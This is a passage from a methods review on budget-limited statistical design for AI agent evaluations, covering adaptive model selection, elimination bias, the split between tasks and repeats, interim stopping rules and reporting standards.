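Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on pools of 1,000 models whose top two differed by one to three percentage points. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to have a 95% chance of identifying the best model. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worse than UCB-E throughout. The predictions relied on complete results from about 2,200 older models, but a research benchmark may have such results for only five or ten.

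### Finding the top few models with a stated error rate

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, address the fixed-confidence form with PACE, a method that identifies the best K models without ranking them against each other. Every possible set of K models gets its own betting account, as in the tests based on e-values. The bets are on differences between models' scores on the same question. PACE rules out a set when its account reaches $20 and stops testing when one set remains.

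Choosing the best five of 15 models means considering 3,003 possible sets, but the 5% error limit needs no correction for the number of sets. This is because the method can give a wrong answer only if it rules out the true best set, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each new question normally goes only to models that some of the remaining sets include and others leave out. Occasional rounds test every model, so a skipped model can return, which successive halving does not allow.

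On six benchmarks with 15 models each, PACE found the top five with 36% to 38% fewer model queries than RankCS, an earlier anytime-valid method that also drops models during the evaluation. PACE needed 46% to 68% fewer queries than RankCS when it only had to decide whether one named model belonged in the top five.

The error guarantee still requires too many runs for most research evaluations. In Kuang and Xia's simulations with ten models, finding the top three took an average of 716 queries when the third and fourth models were 12 percentage points apart, and 26,156 when they were 1.5 points apart. If each query were a run taking 10 H100-hours, even the easier case would take 7,160 H100-hours. If the third and fourth models are exactly tied, any method with a 5% error limit has at least a 90% chance of never stopping. The evaluator therefore needs a maximum budget, as with Wald's test.

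### Ranking the leaders more carefully

An evaluator may want a rough ranking of every model, with more precision near the top. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) give each pair of models a weight that reflects how much a mistake in their order matters. They prove that if every model's score is equally noisy, the best number of runs for a model is proportional to the square root of its weight. When the weight is 1/rank², the second-ranked model gets half as many runs as the leader, the third gets a third as many, and so on. With eight models and 240 runs, the leader would get about 88 runs and the last model 11.

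They replayed 37 translation contests in which people had scored every translation. The contests averaged 15 systems and 570 items. They measured success with a rank correlation that penalizes mistakes near the top most heavily. Averaged over different budgets, the correlation was 0.951 for sampling by rank, 0.949 for successive rejects and 0.924 for equal allocation. Successive rejects, the simpler method, therefore achieved nearly all of the gain over equal allocation.

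### When models differ in cost per run

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) study evaluations in which a judge picks the better of two models' answers. They assume that one model beats every other more than half the time, so the evaluator can eliminate a model by showing that any one rival beats it more than half the time. The best rival to use for this is the one that provides the most evidence per dollar, which may be a cheaper model rather than the strongest one.

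For example, suppose model C costs $20 per run. It wins 30% of its comparisons with the best model, which costs $60 per run, and 35% of those with a middling model, which costs $20. The expected evidence from one comparison is

d = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

where p is C's chance of winning. This gives 0.082 for the best model and 0.046 for the middling one. Dividing by the combined cost of both runs, $80 or $40, makes the comparison with the middling model about 11% more efficient.

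*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) combines scores, uncertainty and costs into one number for each model, its Gittins index. If the evaluator could stop and accept another model with a known score, the index is the lowest such score at which paying for more tests of the current model would no longer be worthwhile. It is higher for models that look promising, have uncertain scores or are cheap to test. The paper's method, GittinsEval, tests the model with the highest index and stops when that model has already completed the benchmark.

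On mathematics, commonsense, instruction-following and academic-knowledge benchmarks, GittinsEval often found a model with nearly the best score for 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything. Its stopping rule usually ended testing at 1% to 10% of that cost. Its advantage over UCB-E was greatest with 1,500 candidates. Methods that tested each selected candidate on the whole benchmark sometimes did better when there were few questions. These savings are somewhat optimistic for a new evaluation, because Xie and colleagues tuned the trade-off between score and cost on the same benchmarks, and one of their two versions took its prior from the results it was tested on. The method has no error guarantee if its assumptions about how scores are distributed are wrong.

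Cost differences between models matter less in research evaluations, because GPU time is a large part of the cost of running every model. In PostTrainBench, model fees ranged from about $1 to $33 per run, but a run that uses its full ten hours also costs up to $30 in GPU time, so the total for such runs varies by a factor of about two. Giving each surviving model the same tasks keeps the comparison simple and wastes little money. If some agents routinely stop after two hours, the cost difference is larger, and the evaluator can give those agents extra repeats on the same tasks.

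### What elimination costs

Eliminated models have imprecise scores. In the eight-model example, the 95% interval for a claim about new tasks is about ±0.30 for a model dropped after ten tasks, compared with ±0.17 under equal allocation and ±0.11 for a finalist. The true order of the four models dropped in the first round could therefore be almost anything. Their scores also tend to be too low, because a model with an unlucky first batch gets no later runs to correct its score. If all eight models had a true success rate of 0.40, the measured scores of the four eliminated first would average about 0.31.

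The winner's score, by contrast, is biased upward, because luck probably accounts for part of it. This happens even when every model gets the same number of runs. If eight models with a true success rate of 0.40 each attempt the same 30 tasks, the highest score will average about 0.50. Successive halving reduces this bias to at most 0.07, because the finalists attempt more tasks, but does not remove it. GittinsEval guards against a similar problem by subtracting one standard deviation from each model's estimated score before recommending a model. This makes its early recommendations more stable but does not give an unbiased score for the winner.

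The evaluator can get an unbiased score for the winner by running it again and using only the new results, as after an early stop. To support a claim about performance on new tasks, running it on 20 new tasks would take 200 H100-hours and give a standard error of 0.11. If the budget doesn't cover this, scoring the winner only on the last round's 40 tasks limits the bias to about 0.04. Those 40 tasks also allow an ordinary paired test between the two finalists, since the evaluator chose both before seeing their results on those tasks. The measured gap must exceed about 0.18 to be significant.

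The order of tasks can also decide which model survives. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while model B succeeds on 70% and 50%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, B scores 60% and A scores 50%. If the first batch contains only easy tasks, A leads by 20 percentage points, and B may be eliminated before it is tested on any hard tasks.

Zouhar and colleagues found that putting the easiest items first lowered the rank correlation from 0.949 to 0.749 for successive rejects, but only from 0.924 to 0.873 for equal allocation. One reason is that eliminated models kept high averages from easy items while the survivors went on to harder ones. Estimating each item's difficulty and adjusting the scores raised the correlation for successive rejects to 0.912. That adjustment assumes an item is equally hard for every model, so it would not have helped model B.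 Randomizing the task order, or giving every batch the same mix of easy and hard tasks, is better protection.

### When to test every model equally

Equal allocation is better when the evaluator must report every model's absolute capability. A safety evaluation, for example, may need to determine whether each of eight models exceeds a threshold, and the fifth-ranked model can still exceed it. Equal allocation is also better when every position in the ranking matters, because under Zouhar and colleagues' theorem all the models then have the same weight and therefore receive the same number of runs.

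Elimination helps little when only two or three models are in contention, or when all the models are likely to score similarly. It also makes the results less useful later, because choosing informative tasks or predicting scores requires past models' results on every task, and eliminated models are missing results for most tasks.

An evaluator can get usable scores for all eight models, and a good chance of finding the best, by running all eight on 20 tasks and then the top two on 40 more. This also takes 240 runs in total. Each model's interval then extends at most about 0.21 on each side. With the success rates in the first example, this method picks the best model about 89% of the time, compared with 91% for successive halving and 83% for equal allocation.

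## One budget spent in several ways

Suppose an evaluator has 2,400 H100-hours (100 days on one GPU) to find out which of two models is better at AI research. That is enough for 240 ten-hour runs, or 120 per model. The GPU time costs $6,000 to $7,200, and model fees could bring the total to about $12,000. Both models use the same scaffold and attempt the same tasks. The variances are the same as in the running example, and the models' success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, so the true gap between them has a variance of 0.04 from task to task.

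### Dividing 120 runs per model

The table applies the earlier formulas for new-task claims to four designs. The smallest detectable gap is the true difference that the evaluation would detect 80% of the time. It is larger in the last column because the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from the results.

| Tasks × runs per model | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of one model's score | Detectable gap, variances known | Detectable gap, variances estimated |
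|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 × 1 | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 40 × 3 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 12 × 10 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 4 × 30 | 0.111 | 0.162 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Running 120 tasks once each gives the most precise estimates of both the gap and one model's score. Running 40 tasks three times each raises the standard error of the gap by only 12%, but raises the standard error of one model's score by 35%. With 12 tasks and ten repeats, the increases are 46% and 118%. For a fixed-benchmark claim, the standard error of the gap is 0.048 in every row.

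The evaluator can also mix the designs, for example by running 100 tasks once and a random 20 of them a second time. The standard error for the gap is then 0.054, and the 20 repeated tasks provide a rough estimate of run variance.

Published advice on repeats differs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because two agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. Developers can work on the tasks that one agent always fails, but if the other fails unpredictably, nobody knows when to rely on it. The Princeton researchers run each task five times. With 120 runs per model, that covers 24 tasks and gives a standard error of 0.063 for the gap between models. Matching the precision of 120 single runs would take 50% more runs. The extra runs are reasonable for someone who needs to know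 how consistent an agent is, but they are a lot for someone who only wants to know which model is better on average.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI evaluators, advises evaluators to choose the numbers of test items and trials by weighing statistical power against the budget, but it doesn't recommend specific numbers. It mainly covers simpler automated tests, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

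### Thirty runs on each of four tasks

A safety evaluator may care about four particular tasks because an agent that could do them would be dangerous. With 30 runs per model on each task, an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If all 30 runs fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 9.5%, compared with 26% if there are only ten runs and all fail, and 63% if there are only three. To be 95% confident that the limits hold for all four tasks at once, the evaluator has to raise each limit from 9.5% to 13.6%.

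Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran even more repeats on their flight-delay task, with 52 runs per pairing. This let them describe the distribution of results on the task and study the effect of a user picking among several attempts. They could not infer from these runs how the same agents would do on other tasks, nor could they have done so from 30 runs on each of four hand-picked tasks.

### One look after 20 tasks

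The design with 40 tasks and three repeats can be split into two batches of 20 tasks, taken in random order. With one O'Brien–Fleming look between the batches, the evaluator stops after 120 runs in total if the measured gap exceeds about 0.23. Otherwise, the evaluator runs the second batch, and the final gap must exceed 0.114, compared with 0.113 without the look.

The look saves few runs unless one model is far ahead. The evaluation would stop early about 6% of the time if the true gap were 0.10, 20% if it were 0.16 and 60% if it were 0.25. This would save an average of about 7, 24 and 72 runs, respectively. If the true gap were 0.16, the evaluations that stopped early would report an average gap of 0.27.

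### Which conclusions each design permits

The second column of the table gives the 95% upper limit on a model's success rate at one task if every run on that task fails. The third gives the standard error of the estimated run variance for one model when the true run variance is 0.14. For the last two designs, the standard error is calculated assuming that success rates follow a beta distribution.

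| Design | Limit if all runs on a task fail | Error in run variance | Conclusions it permits | Conclusions it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 × 1 | 95% | no estimate | Which model is better on tasks of this kind; each model's mean success rate | Which tasks a model is better or worse at; how consistent it is |
| 40 × 3 | 63% | 0.026 | The same, slightly less precisely; how consistent each model is on average | Which model is better at a single task |
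| 40 × 3, stopped at the look | 63% | 0.037 | Which model is better on tasks of this kind | How large its lead is, without a correction or new runs |
| 12 × 10 | 26% | 0.030 | The gap on these 12 tasks; very large differences on single tasks | Modest differences on new tasks |
| 4 × 30 | 9.5% | 0.046 | Whether an agent can do a named task, or a limit on how often | A general ranking or mean success rate |

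Forty tasks with three repeats each give a slightly better estimate of the average run variance than 12 tasks with ten repeats each, because run variance differs from task to task.

The missing estimate in the first row matters little for the comparison, because the evaluator can still use the new-task standard error of 0.052 for a claim about the same 120 tasks, which is only 7% more than the correct 0.048. It matters much more for claims about individual tasks. If two models had identical success rates on every task, the first would still succeed where the second failed on about 14% of tasks, or 17 out of 120, and the reverse would happen on another 17. An evaluator comparing an old model with its replacement could easily mistake the first 17 for tasks on which the new model is worse. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of research on agents' tools and skills, says that a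 claim about how many tasks have become harder for an agent needs repeated runs of each task, with error limits that hold for all the tasks together.

One unusual task can also distort an average when there are few repeats. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 after one run, largely because it led by 0.300 on a single task. The difference later fell to 0.0035, and its interval included zero.

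Three repeats are too few to compare two models on one task. Even if one model succeeds three times and the other never does, an exact test gives p = 0.10. With ten repeats, eight successes against two gives p = 0.02. But an evaluator who searches all 12 tasks for differences has to correct for making 12 comparisons, and would then need a result such as nine successes against one.

None of these designs shows that one model is better than another regardless of scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, and their estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across nine benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement. To compare the models themselves, the evaluator could divide each model's 120 runs between two scaffolds, with 20 tasks and three repeats in each. In the earlier ranking example, this split was more reliable than running 40 tasks in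 one scaffold.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the standard error of the gap on new tasks if the running example's values are wrong.

| Assumption | 120 × 1 | 40 × 3 | 12 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.075 |
| Lower run variance (ICC of 0.74 instead of 0.42) | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.083 |
| Less similar models (correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.8) | 0.058 | 0.073 | 0.111 |

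Zhou and colleagues measured a median ICC of 0.74 on programming problems. If research runs were that consistent, three repeats would give a standard error 31% larger than single runs of new tasks, instead of 12% larger. If the pilot suggests that run variance is low, or that the correlation is low because the models are good at different things, the evaluator has a stronger reason to use as many tasks as possible.

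The best design changes when new tasks are expensive. Suppose the 2,400 H100-hours have to pay for the tasks as well, and each task uses as much of the budget as five runs. The evaluator could then afford:

- 34 tasks with one run per model, for a standard error of 0.097
- 21 tasks with three, for 0.080
- 16 tasks with five, for 0.077
- 9 tasks with ten, for 0.087

Five repeats are now the most precise of these choices, and single runs the least. Even with five repeats, the smallest detectable gap rises to about 0.22, because the tasks take a third of the budget.

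The contrast is greater if building each task takes an engineer a week and costs $3,000. Preparing 120 tasks would then cost $360,000, against $12,000 for the runs, while preparing 12 would cost $36,000. At that price, most evaluators would use an existing benchmark, and few research benchmarks have 120 tasks. With 75 tasks, the size of MLE-bench, the evaluator could run every task once with each model and a random 45 of them a second time. The standard error of the gap would be 0.056, slightly lower than with 40 tasks and three repeats. With 28 tasks, the size of PostTrainBench, four repeats would give a standard error of 0.063, or more if tasks that share a target benchmark are similarly difficult.

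### Where the normal approximation is weak

Most of these figures assume that measured gaps follow a normal distribution with a known standard error. This approximation is good for 120 tasks but poor for four. A 95% interval should extend 2.20 estimated standard errors to either side of the gap with 12 tasks, and 3.18 with four, instead of 1.96. The interim look also needs correcting because only 20 tasks are finished. Its threshold of about p < 0.005 corresponds to 3.2 estimated standard errors, so the evaluator should stop only if the gap exceeds about 0.26, not 0.23.

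Resampling the tasks does not solve this. *DeltaScience* calculates its intervals by drawing 5,000 new sets of tasks, with replacement, from the benchmark's 65 tasks. It keeps every system's results on each chosen task, which preserves the pairing. This method works well with 65 tasks, but the interval would be about 15% too narrow with 12 tasks and only about half the correct width with four.

When each model runs each task once, the evidence comes only from tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. About 38 of 120 tasks would fall into this group. Suppose 36 do, and one model solves 24 of them while the other solves 12. The normal approximation gives p = 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 limit, but an exact sign test gives p = 0.065. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* uses the exact test for this reason when it has one run per task. However, in Huang's replay of finished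 benchmarks, replacing the resampling rule with an exact test raised the share of AppWorld's tasks needed from 15% to 25%.

The ordinary standard error formula is least accurate when success rates are near 0 or 1. After 30 failures in 30 runs, it gives a standard error of zero, although the true success rate could be almost 10%. A Wilson interval, which keeps a nonzero width at the extremes, runs from 0 to 11%. Hardy and colleagues avoided normal approximations because such approximations are especially misleading for very weak or very strong agents.

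Normally distributed totals on a large benchmark give little reason to assume the same on a small one. Bjarnason and colleagues tested whether the totals from ten sweeps were normally distributed and found no clear departure in 11 of 12 cases. But each total covered 500 tasks, and a test on ten totals can reveal only a severe departure. An evaluator with 12 tasks should instead simulate the planned analysis with plausible success rates and count how often it finds a difference between equal models.

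### What the report must state

Readers can judge a design only if the report describes it, and many reports leave out important details. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against a checklist that includes statistical significance, guidance on interpretation and comparison with baselines. None met every reporting criterion, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published machine learning results, shows how an evaluator can use the checklist. It reports the variance between runs, compares agents with reproduced baselines and acknowledges that its main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

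McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which they say others could extend to AI self-improvement. A report meets their minimum standard for uncertainty if it gives a confidence interval or standard error, but it must also give the number of runs to get full credit. For expensive research runs, the minimum should include both the number of runs and the number of tasks. When a score of 0.40 from 120 runs is used to estimate performance on new tasks, its standard error is 0.045 if the runs cover 120 tasks and 0.097 if they cover 12.

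NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance in January 2026 that covers agents and has a part on analyzing and reporting results. Combining published advice with the needs of a small budget gives the following list:

1. The claim and the tasks. The report should say whether the result is about these tasks or new ones, how many tasks there are, how many sources they come from, and how the benchmark's builders and the evaluator chose them.
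2. The systems. This means the exact model version, scaffold, tools, time limit and computing budget. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds the rules for memory and retries, because changing either can change what an agent achieves.
3. The runs for each model on each task. The evaluator should publish the outcome of every run. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends giving each one an identifier that links its instructions, record of actions, score and resource use.
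4. The variances. The report should give the between-task variance, the run variance and the variance of the gap between models, with a standard error for each claim. If there were no repeats, it should say that it has no estimate of run variance.
5. The stopping rule and every look. This includes the thresholds, when each look took place and what the evaluator did next. McCaslin and colleagues also ask what results would have contradicted the conclusion, and whether the evaluator registered those conditions in advance.
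6. Changes to the plan. NAAIMES advises recording what changed in the instructions or scoring, why, and how it affected the results.
7. Runs that the evaluator planned but did not make, lost or excluded, with the reason for each.
8. Comparisons that remain unresolved. *Contain, Conform, Compare* words these as "no difference was detected", because its experiments were too small to show that two agents were equal.

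Missing runs need particular care when each model has only 120 runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 48 runs, fails in 60 and crashes in 12. Its success rate is 0.40 if the evaluator counts the crashes as failures and 0.44 if the evaluator leaves them out. It would be 0.50 if all 12 crashed runs would otherwise have succeeded. The first two rates differ by about three-quarters of the standard error of the gap between models with 40 tasks, so reporting only one of them could mislead readers about which model is ahead.

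Evaluations often lose runs to incomplete attempts or exclusions. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated each configuration on the same task, 42% of the groups of repeats contained both completed and uncompleted attempts. They warn that a ranking based only on completed runs may depend on which runs finish. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) clearly reports that every experimental condition had three completed sweeps, but five conditions kept only two after exclusions.

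Evaluators also differ in how they score runs that break the rules. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues give an agent caught cheating the score of the untrained model, while Kampa and colleagues disqualify the run. Either rule is defensible, but evaluators need to report which one they used and how many runs it affected. Kampa and colleagues' leaderboard also lets entries with more runs replace those with fewer, whatever the scores. This prevents a lucky early result from standing forever, but more runs on the same seven tasks provide little more evidence about performance on new tasks.

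For the design with 40 tasks and one look, a short statement of invented results could read:

The evaluator drew 40 papers at random from 1,400 eligible ones and built a task from each. Two systems with the same scaffold attempted every task three times. System A succeeded in 55% of runs and system B in 40%. The gap of 15 percentage points has a standard error of 4.8 points for these tasks and 5.8 for new tasks built from the same 1,400 papers. The 95% interval for new tasks is 3 to 27 points. The evaluator planned one interim check after 20 tasks and would have stopped early if p was below 0.005. The gap was then 18 points (p = 0.04), so testing continued. Hardware faults ended six of the 240 planned runs, and the evaluator repeated all six before seeing any scores. These results do not show which system is better at any single task, or whether A would still lead with a different scaffold.
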